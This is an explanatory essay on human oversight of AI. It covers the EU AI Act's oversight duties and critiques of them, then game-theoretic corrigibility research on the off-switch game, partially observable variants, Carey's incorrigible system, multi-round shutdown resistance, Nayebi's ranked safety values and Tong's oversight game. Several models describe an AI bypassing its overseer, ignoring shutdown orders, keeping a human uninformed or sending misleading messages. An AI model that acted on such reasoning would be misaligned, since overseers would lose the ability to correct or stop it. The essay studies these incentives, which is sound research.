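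| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a violence-risk tool |
| Behaviour | Operators are able to do it | An Uber test driver was watching a show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Behaviour | Operators have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

The cases illustrate the list but do not test it. The EDPS chose examples in which oversight failed, so they cannot show how often it succeeds. A few also fit only loosely. For instance, the exam regulator's advisers were not reviewing individual grades.

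The list is most useful for showing how many different faults can leave an override unused. The Polish advisers had the right to change a job seeker's classification, but some lost even that formal authority when their managers banned overrides. The Australian welfare staff could have stopped a false debt notice, but their managers rewarded speed. Better training would have done little to solve either problem.

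### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan, and some that police use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
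- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

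These duties do not apply yet. They were mostly due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 addresses several of the assumptions that the EDPS identifies as mistaken, especially those about the means to override, but it does much less about the cost of checking. The overseer whose check costs 4 and is worth 2.50 would do best to approve everything, even if she understood the system perfectly, knew all about automation bias and had a stop button on her desk. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that she must catch.

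### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. A government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, and blame that human when it fails. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve it.

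Under Spanish law, a nominal overseer can lower the standard a system has to meet. A 2015 law requires public bodies to have automated decisions supervised and audited, but Eticas points out that it covers only decisions in which no human takes part. VioGén is exempt because an officer confirms each score, though this exemption is harder to defend the less the officer actually contributes.

The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism. It warns that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and says that systems which violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than supervised. But it recommends oversight as one safeguard among several. Following Sterz and colleagues (2024), it says that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on her judgement and suitable intentions. On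 this view, Green has shown that oversight often fails because organisations neglect these conditions, a failing they could correct.

In a 2023 article that the EDPS also discusses, Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will be biased or make mistakes. Organisations would have to justify each system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, publish evidence of how well the oversight works and answer to the courts. Laux concedes that this would not make AI systems free of risk. It could also fail where the whole organisation shares a bias, because a second reviewer from the same office may approve the same unfair decision.

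Defenders of oversight can also point out that without the officers, nobody could raise a VioGén score that was plainly too low. Few people told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Spain would be better off without the system. These are reasons not to abolish oversight, but Green mainly demands evidence that oversight works before a government relies on it.

The EDPS describes airport security software that collects such evidence by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. It tells the screener at once whether she caught them. This measures how many threats she finds and gives her a reason to keep looking when real ones are rare. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example earned a bonus worth 200 for each planted error she found, and 2% of decisions contained one. Since she detects 50% of errors, the bonus would raise the value of each check by 2, to 4.50, which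 exceeds its cost of 4. Planting errors is harder when nobody can be certain which decision is correct, as when assessing a woman's risk of another attack.

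## Would a better-informed system let itself be switched off?

An override works only if the system accepts it. A simple ordering program cannot refuse, but a more capable system might find a way to, and it could have a reason. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a system cannot finish its task, whatever that is, once somebody has switched it off.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who wrote that such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition and compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him, perhaps through legal technicalities. A later definition, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley,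 requires that a system neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition against causing it, since encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the system's actions would lead to a catastrophe.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know *U* and she does. It moves first and can:

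- act at once without giving her a chance to stop it, which earns *U*;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it, earning *U*, or switches the robot off, earning 0.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over everything *U* might be. Without the human's answer, the robot can only choose between acting and switching off based on which is better on average, which yields max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting never yields less, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0.

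Suppose the action has an 80% chance of earning 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20. Acting at once earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for the overseer's decision earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone.

This works because her decision is evidence about *U*. If the robot were equally likely to lose power whether the action was good or bad, as in a thunderstorm, a shutdown would not be evidence about *U*, and the robot would do best to protect itself. A robot that is already certain of *U* also has nothing to learn from her. If it is certain that the action is good and there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it, it does best to bypass her.

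### How much human error will the robot tolerate?

People do make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what the robot should do for any belief about *U* and any rate of human error. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting then earns

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.2 × 20 × *ε* = 8 − 12*ε*,

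which is more than 4 as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

The robot tolerates much less error when it is better informed. In the table, the gain stays at 10 and the loss at 20, but the robot's confidence that the action is good varies.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot should bypass her |
|---|---|---|---|
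| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the robot should bypass a person who is right 99 times out of 100. If its estimate of 99.9% is correct, bypassing her is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

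A designer might try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore argues that deference depends on the "information architecture" as well as on how well the robot's confidence matches its accuracy.

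### A human who does not know everything

The Off-Switch Game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. This assumption fails for a shop owner who cannot see demand, and for anyone who delegated a task because the system had better information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a robot may lack some vital fact that the human has, but they do not analyse cases where the human lacks a fact that the robot has.

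*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. The system has the same three options as before, and both sides still gain and lose the same amounts. The researchers look for the optimal policy pair, meaning the rule of behaviour for the human and the rule for the system that together earn the most on average.

In the main example, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives the payoffs below, and not running it gives a payoff of 0.

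| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Code that matches the computer's version deletes the files, and it deletes them faster on version 2.0. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on a version 2.0 computer only fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. If the human has version 1.0, saying yes earns 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, saying yes earns −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she agrees. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, while she answers as before.

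| Computer and code | Assistant always waits | Assistant asks only about modern code | If both knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, legacy | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Version 1.0, modern | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2.0, legacy | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Version 2.0, modern | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 | 2 |

All of the gain comes from the first row. A human with version 1.0 refuses legacy code that would have worked, because she can't tell it from modern code that would crash her computer. When the assistant has legacy code, running it yields an average of 1, while asking her yields an average of −½. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. Even an assistant that shares the human's goal exactly and works for a perfectly rational person should therefore act without asking her half the time.

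The assistant's requests also become informative. If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern, which Garber and colleagues call implicit communication. The inference does not change her answer in this game, but it can in others.

### The better-informed party should decide

The solution is simple when one side knows everything useful that the other knows, even if it doesn't know everything. If that side is the human, there is an optimal policy pair in which the system always waits, and if it is the system, there is one in which it never waits. The original Off-Switch Game is a special case of the first kind, since the human knew *U* and the robot had nothing to add. An example of the second is a shop program that sees demand and works for an owner who sees nothing.

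This resembles Aghion and Tirole's account, in which real authority passes to whoever has the information. But in their model the uninformed boss chooses to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, whereas here the system may act without asking its human overseer.

Communication can turn a mixed case into a simple one. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would know everything relevant and could make every decision, with the full average payoff of 2. If she instead told the assistant which version she had, it could make every decision with the same average payoff. Only the first arrangement keeps the human's off switch in use, so a designer who cares about control should have the system report to the human before having her report to the system.

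### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues found that, between these extremes, giving the human more information or the system less does not always make the system wait more often. They also found that some communication is not always better for deference than none.

In a variant of the file game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

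| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses to run version 1 code, which loses on average, and agrees to run version 2 code. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of code, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Then she learns the full number. She still refuses on version 1.0 but now agrees on version 1.1, which is correct for type B code and wrong for type A. With type A code, her answers across the three versions now earn 0, −2 and 3, a total of 1. Before she learned the full number, they earned 0, 0 and 3, a total of 3. Running type A code without asking earns 1, −2 and 3, a total of 2, so the assistant stops asking about type A. The average payoff still rises to 4/3 because the extra information improved her answers about type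 B.

A less informed system may also ask the human less often. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. Only the human knows whether she is a novice or an expert.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs fixes them without asking when there are many, because that helps everyone. Otherwise it asks first, and novices agree while experts refuse. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike. Acting without asking earns a total of 8 across those two columns, while asking earns 7, because experts would refuse help even when they needed it. The assistant therefore asks only when there are few bugs, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

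Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant handles three kinds of code and cannot label its requests, so it does best to ask about all of them. If it gains two labels, the best plan may be to use one for each of two kinds and run the third without asking, because a shared label would leave the human unsure which kind she was approving. With three labels, it could go back to asking every time. With the payoffs in Garber and colleagues' example, always asking ties with the plan that asks less, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie, so the claim holds.

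Extra information or communication never reduces the best average payoff in these games. When the human learns the full version number, the system asks her less often and she is better off. This guarantee holds only if she takes the system's policy into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores the fact that the system has chosen to ask. In one example, giving this human more information reduces the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. A system in that game would have a reason to keep her uninformed, a problem that arises more generally when systems can shape what people observe.

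### A loyal system can look like a faulty one

Garber and colleagues assume that the human and the system share a payoff, that both know the structure of the game, that they interact only once, that the human is rational and that asking her does not reduce the payoff. They present the results as a warning, because odd incentives appear even under these favourable conditions. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

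The most important assumption for interpreting the results is that the human and the system share the same payoff. In the model, a system that avoids shutdown does so for the human's benefit, so she has no reason to object. A real overseer cannot directly observe the system's payoff. The owner of a version 2.0 computer would find that her assistant bypassed her about half the time, and that the code failed whenever it bypassed her. The assistant would be following the best policy given that it didn't know her version, but an assistant with the wrong objective could produce the same record.

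She may therefore prefer an assistant that always waits, even though it earns less when nothing is wrong. Suppose one assistant in 100 has a wrong objective and does serious damage if it can bypass her, but none if it has to wait. If the other 99 can bypass her, she gains 7/4 − 1 = 0.75 from each, or about 74 in total. If the faulty one would do more damage than that, she is better off requiring all 100 to wait.

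Garber and colleagues also point out that the payoff may omit some of the human's preferences, even if it is the best available description of what she acts to achieve. A policy that maximises it is then optimal only in the model, and designers have to decide how much payoff to give up for deference.

### When the system's model of the human is wrong

Ryan Carey had already questioned whether uncertainty about human preferences could replace a working off switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined systems that share the human's goal by design but contain a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the Off-Switch Game, in which a machine learns what a person wants from her behaviour.)

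In his example, a risky action earns the human 2 in one situation and loses her 50 in another. The situations are equally likely, and only she knows which applies. A safe action earns 1 in both. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the system count the loss as a gain. A system with this error prefers the risky action in either situation, so nothing she tells it about the situation can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The error and the bad situation coincide 5% of the time, which adds an average loss of 2.5. That is more than she can earn in the remaining cases, so on average she would do better without the system.

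If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. A sound system then yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, averaging 0.9. But the hard-coding fails if the system can avoid the point where the instruction takes effect, because a faulty system will avoid it.

Carey considers two ways to remove that incentive by changing the system's reward. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a sound system shut down, so the human gains nothing. The second is utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal, which in its simplest form gives the system, on shutdown, the reward it expected to earn by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the system's reward but fails if it slightly increases it, perhaps because the system can use the switch's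 parts for something else.

The 10% error rate is an assumption, so the example does not show how common such errors are. The example matters because people most need an off switch when something else in the design has gone wrong, yet the Off-Switch Game guarantees deference only when the system's beliefs about what the human might want are correct. Carey therefore recommends putting shutdown in a small module that programmers can verify separately, and giving the rest of the system no incentive to remove it. He thought such systems were feasible but did not design one.

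The system may also need to know the human's position. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions under which a system that learns human values will shut down whenever a vigilant person would want it to. One condition is that the system knows what the person observes. But Garber and colleagues' result implies that a system that knows everything the person observes doesn't need to ask her, so she would be relying on it to infer that she would want it off.

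### More than one decision

The Off-Switch Game ends after one decision, but a system that expects to make many loses more if it is switched off. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds in which a robot can take either of two actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot can infer that the first action is harmful, but the second might still be useful. If the second is equally likely to gain or lose 5 per round, staying on to ask about it has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 × 99, or about 248, while shutting down earns 0, so the robot ignores the instruction.

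This problem goes away if the human can also answer "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on". She then has no reason to order a shutdown while a useful action remains. A shutdown order is therefore evidence that nothing else is worth trying, and the robot has no reason to resist it.

Human error is harder to deal with when a robot proposes a long plan instead of a single action. If a person judges each step correctly 95% of the time and her errors are independent, she judges all of a ten-step plan correctly only about 60% of the time. As her judgement becomes less reliable, the robot has more reason to disregard it. Freedman and Gleave suggest having her approve small steps one at a time. A commenter on their essay objects that small steps are not always easy to judge, since nobody could assess the consequences of sending individual bits over the internet.

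Frequent questions also take up the human's time, so the robot has to decide when a question is worth her time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this decision as a separate problem from learning what she wants.

Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in the fact that their robots, when they fail, usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action that prompted the shutdown order. The essay therefore suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The same commenter doubts that this makes the approach safe. The commenter thinks human mistakes do little harm if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the serious failures come from a wrong model of human behaviour or values. This is essentially Carey's objection. The robots' tendency to pause does not resolve it, because Carey's faulty system goes ahead with the harmful action.

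### Putting deference ahead of the task

In the Off-Switch Game, the robot defers only because deferring helps it achieve something else. Designers could make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a system that scores its behaviour on five separate measures, in order of priority:

1. Waiting for the human's decision, which scores +1, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1.
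2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Sending only true messages.
4. Avoiding large or irreversible side effects.
5. Doing the task.

The system adds up the scores after multiplying each by a weight, from *α*₁ for waiting down to *α*₅ for the task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task cannot outweigh a failure to defer. If *B* is the largest amount the task can gain or lose, one of the conditions is

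*α*₁ > *α*₃ + ½*α*₄ + *Bα*₅.

The system loses 2*α*₁ by acting alone instead of waiting. It could gain at most 2*α*₃ + *α*₄ + 2*Bα*₅ from the third, fourth and fifth measures, so the condition ensures that waiting is always better.

In the original file game, *B* is 5, and weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 are sufficient. When the assistant has legacy code, bypassing the human would improve the expected result of the task by 1.5 points but lose 46 points for failing to defer. The assistant therefore always waits, whatever either side knows, and none of the reversals that Garber and colleagues describe can occur. However, the average payoff is 1 instead of 7/4.

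Communication can remove that loss. In Nayebi's version of the game, the assistant can send messages, and the lower-priority task score rewards useful ones. If the assistant tells the human that the code is legacy, it can wait for her decision and still earn the full 2. The loss returns when the assistant has more information than it can put into a message she can understand.

Nayebi's main guarantee covers a single decision by a system that has exactly these scores. A second result covers systems that learn the scores imperfectly. It shows that the chance of failure is at most proportional to the largest error in the learned total, plus any shortfall in the system's planning. This limit is useful when the errors are small, but a sign error like Carey's would be large, and the limit would then guarantee very little. Nayebi also extends the main guarantee to systems that make many decisions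 and create other systems. But he proves that no general procedure can determine whether a system that someone can modify arbitrarily will ever stop being corrigible.

Training might produce deference without such an explicit ranking. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's argument that a system rewarded for deferring, and penalised for avoiding shutdown, could plausibly become corrigible and stay that way. This depends largely on whether the learned behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The off-switch models cannot show whether it does, because they assume that the system maximises a known payoff.

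A system that always waits also relies on the human to stop harmful actions. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can do more harm than good. Suppose a crash in the file game loses the human 15 instead of 5, and she approves every request without thinking. The assistant waits each time, as it should, but the human still loses an average of 2 per task. To show that his system benefits people, Nayebi has to assume that switching it off does no harm on average, and that the human always switches it off when her information suggests that the action would be worse than stopping. An overseer who approves everything because checking takes too much effort does not meet the second condition.

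## When should a system ask for oversight, and when will the overseer listen?

If an overseer approves whatever the system proposes, a system that can predict her approval has no reason to ask for permission, even when it has detected a danger she cannot see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the system and the overseer gain and lose the same amounts from every outcome.

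In Tong's game, the system knows whether its proposed action is safe, and the human knows how much she values each possible result. The system can act at once or ask. The human can trust the system, which lets the action go ahead, or oversee it, which in the simplest version means accepting or rejecting the proposal. She cannot stop an action the system takes without asking. Tong borrows these choices from *The Oversight Game*, in which neither side has private information.

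### A robot and a damaged shelf

Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. The robot's cameras and force sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound. The floor operator who supervises the robot cannot read the sensor data and has no background in robotics.

| Result of the grasp | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is sound | Chance if it is damaged |
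|---|---|---|---|
| Stack falls and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item drops | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 80% | 0% |

On average, the grasp is worth +430 with a sound bracket and −840 with a damaged one. The operator puts the chance of damage at 0.30, so she expects

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49.

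Rejecting the grasp earns 0, so she prefers to let it go ahead.

Now suppose the robot has detected that the bracket is damaged. A request costs 100, and Tong first assumes that the operator does not treat it as evidence about the bracket. The operator would still expect 49 and approve the grasp, so the request would waste 100. The robot therefore acts without asking, and the load will probably fall.

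She would reject the grasp only if she thought the chance of damage, *q*, was high enough that

430(1 − *q*) − 840*q* < 0,

which means *q* must exceed 430/1270, or about 0.34. Her estimate of 0.30 is just below that.

### When a request counts as a warning

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the probability of damage from 0.30 to 1. She expects the grasp to lose 840, so she rejects it.

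The robot does not know what the operator values, so it must still decide whether a warning is worthwhile. Tong assumes two types of operator. One has the values in the table, and the other would want the grasp to go ahead even with a damaged bracket. If the robot thinks the operator is the first type with probability *b*, a warning avoids an average loss of 840*b* but causes a loss of 100. It should warn her if *b* is above 100/840, or about 0.12.

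In the example, *b* is 0.5, so each warning produces an average gain of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. The bracket is damaged 30% of the time, so the gain over never asking is 0.30 × 320 = 96 per grasp. This is an average over the operator in the example, who gains 222, and the other type, who loses 30 because the robot interrupts her without any benefit.

The chance of damage affects how much warnings add, but not whether the robot should warn when it finds damage. If 1% of brackets were damaged, warnings would add just 3.2 per grasp.

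Tong concludes that the avoidable harm comes from requests that carry no credible information. The robot has detected the danger and the operator can stop the grasp, but she has no reason to do so unless she can learn something from the request. Changing what a request means is enough to prevent the loss, without giving her sensor access or robotics training.

When requests do not count as warnings, the operator can be better off with a more dangerous robot. If the chance of damage is 0.33, she approves everything and earns about 11 per grasp. If it is 0.35, she rejects any grasp the robot asks about. The robot then has a reason to ask about damaged brackets, and her average earnings rise to about 245 per grasp (0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100).

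Asking more often does not solve the problem. If the robot asked about every grasp, its requests would give the operator no information. She would approve every grasp, and her average would fall from 49 to −51, which is worse than if she switched the robot off. If 1% of brackets were damaged, she would have reason to ignore every request if the robot raised false alarms about just 2% of the sound ones. Tong therefore suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or scarce enough to be informative.

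### Learning from accidents or from warnings

An operator who ignores a robot's requests may start to take them seriously after seeing what the robot does. In Tong's repeated game, a robot whose proposals are harmful stays that way from round to round, so the operator can learn about the robot from the results.

In the warehouse, the overseer needs to see only one grasp. If the stack falls or the item drops, she knows that something is wrong. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket as with a sound one, so it raises her estimate of the probability of damage from 0.30 to 0.46, which is above the threshold. But learning this way is dangerous, because a grasp with a damaged bracket has a 90% chance of causing an accident.

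Learning takes longer when the results are ambiguous. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds before the operator starts to listen lies between

*L*/*η* and (*L* + *M*)/*η*.

*L* is the distance from her initial estimate to the threshold, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*). *η* is the average evidence per round on the same scale, and *M* is the most evidence of danger a single result can provide.

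Suppose accidents happen in 20% of grasps with a damaged bracket and 10% with a sound one, while the average payoffs stay at −840 and +430. If the operator initially puts the chance of damage at 0.05, *L* is about 2.27, *η* is 0.044 and *M* is 0.69. She would need between 51 and 67 grasps on average, with an expected loss of 840 on each.

The robot could instead send costly warnings before the operator is ready to act on them. Tong assumes that she ignores a request in the current round but takes it into account from the next one. The first warning therefore costs 100 and prevents nothing, but later warnings can stop the grasp. If a payoff one round later is worth a fraction *γ* of the same payoff now, a robot that always warns of damage does better than one that never asks by

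(840*bγ* − 100)/(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* at 0.9, warnings are worthwhile if *b* is above about 0.13, slightly higher than before because of the delay.

This comparison favours warnings because it sets them against a robot that never asks, even after an accident has made the operator willing to listen. In the warehouse example, an early warning would be wasted, because the first grasp goes ahead either way and its result is enough to make her listen next time. Warnings are more useful when she would otherwise need 51 grasps to learn. Tong has not worked out the best combination of warning and waiting.

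The model also leaves out physical conditions that carry over from one round to the next. In the model, a stack that falls in one round does not block the aisle in the next, and the operator can reject a grasp without delaying later work. Lasting damage would make learning from accidents less attractive. Tong does not test the model on people, so the thresholds illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of when real operators start to listen.

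### When the system gains from misleading the overseer

Tong's warnings are credible partly because the robot and the operator share a payoff. If the bracket is sound, a false warning would stop a grasp worth 430 to both of them, so the robot has no reason to send one. This reasoning fails if the robot's objective differs from the operator's.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, are not binding and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a better-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

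Suppose the operator sets the speed of the robot's arm on a scale from 0 to 100. The best speed for her is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the robot has this information. The robot's objective is best met at a speed 5 points higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual speed and the best speed for that side.

The robot cannot credibly report the exact speed. If the operator believed its figures, the robot would do best to add 5 to each one. If she subtracted 5 to compensate, it would do best to add 10. A report that gives only a range can be credible, because the robot can no longer exaggerate slightly. The most informative arrangement has three possible messages.

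| Best speed for the operator | Speed she sets after the message |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

At each boundary, the two nearest speeds are equally good for the robot. For example, when her best speed is 13.3, the robot's is 18.3, which is halfway between 6.7 and 30. The ranges are wider at the top of the scale, where the robot's reports are least believable because it gains from overstating the speed. If its preferred speed differed from hers by 25 points or more, she could learn nothing from its messages. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

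Messages can also be uninformative when the sender and receiver have the same interests. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Tong's robot and operator are in much the same position when the operator gives the robot's requests no weight. A shared understanding of what a request means can solve this problem, but they cannot rely on it when their interests differ.

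Suppose the warehouse robot's objective counts an accident as a loss of only 90. It would never accept a loss of 100 to prevent one, so it would never ask. An operator who had learned that the robot warns of danger would take its silence as a sign that the bracket was sound. A manufacturer might cause the opposite problem if it was liable for accidents but lost nothing from delays. It could program the robot to ask every time, and the requests would stop being informative.

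A system's choices can still be evidence of what benefits the human when their interests differ slightly. *The Oversight Game* shows that if their total payoffs never differ by more than *δ*, the human gains whenever the system gains more than 2*δ* by acting alone instead of asking. If the system gains less than that, she may lose. This result helps only if somebody can put an upper limit on *δ*, which is difficult when the system's objective is in doubt.

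When interests diverge, it can help if sending a message requires the sender to give up some of its own payoff. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a sender who can do this has more ways to communicate than one limited to cheap talk. The loss has to matter to the sender, however. In Tong's game, the loss of 100 for a warning does not penalize a robot whose objective ignores the operator's time.

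The robot could also send evidence that the operator can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A photograph of the cracked bracket would be closer to those models than a warning light would, provided the robot could not alter the photograph.

### Training a system to ask

Designers who can't write down when a system should ask may prefer to train it to decide. *The Oversight Game* tested this with an agent that had learned to cross a grid before the researchers added patches of lava. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know where the agent was going, so she intervened by picking a safe move at random. The researchers trained the agent and the human on the same score, which penalised unsafe moves heavily and deducted a little for each request and each check. Unsafe moves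 fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end both sides intervened in about 28% of steps.

A second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. One copy of a language model acted as the agent and another as the overseer. After training, the agent asked for oversight at 99.4% of the risky steps, and the overseer chose to check at 99.8% of them. At safe steps, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%.

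The results show that two systems can learn when to ask and when to listen without exchanging messages. But the overseer was a language model, trained alongside the agent and rewarded for checking risky steps. A human who has spent all morning approving harmless requests may behave differently. As the paper acknowledges, the method still needs to be tested with real people.

"Learning to defer" is a related technique in which designers train a model to decide some cases itself and hand the rest to a human. The model learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the human's decision. It should hand over a case if

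*m* > *h* + *c*,

where *m* is the model's chance of error on that kind of case, *h* is the human's, and *c* is the cost of asking, expressed on the same scale.

This differs from handing over whatever the model is unsure about. Suppose a model checks photographs of parcels for damage. On dark photographs, it is wrong 20% of the time and a human inspector 25%. On photographs of glossy packaging, it is wrong 8% of the time and the inspector 1%. If asking the inspector is worthwhile only when it cuts the chance of error by more than 2 percentage points, the model should keep the dark photographs and hand over the glossy ones, even though it is more confident about the glossy ones.

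The technique can reproduce the failure in Tong's warehouse. Suppose the training records come from the operator who cannot see the brackets and approves every grasp. She is wrong every time a bracket is damaged, so a model trained on those records would learn never to send her those cases. The model could accurately predict her past performance without identifying the remedy, which is to give her the sensor's finding with the request. Her error rate may also change once the model sends her only the difficult cases, or so many that she has no time to examine them.

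### How often do AI agents ask, and do people listen?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, and a much larger set of individual actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

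Claude's reasons for stopping suggest that the user's private information matters at least as much as the agent's. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask about vague or incomplete instructions in 13%, and to get a password or other access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation before acting, the reason closest to the request in Tong's game. The study does not show how often Claude had found a danger in those cases. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

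Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (periods of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude.

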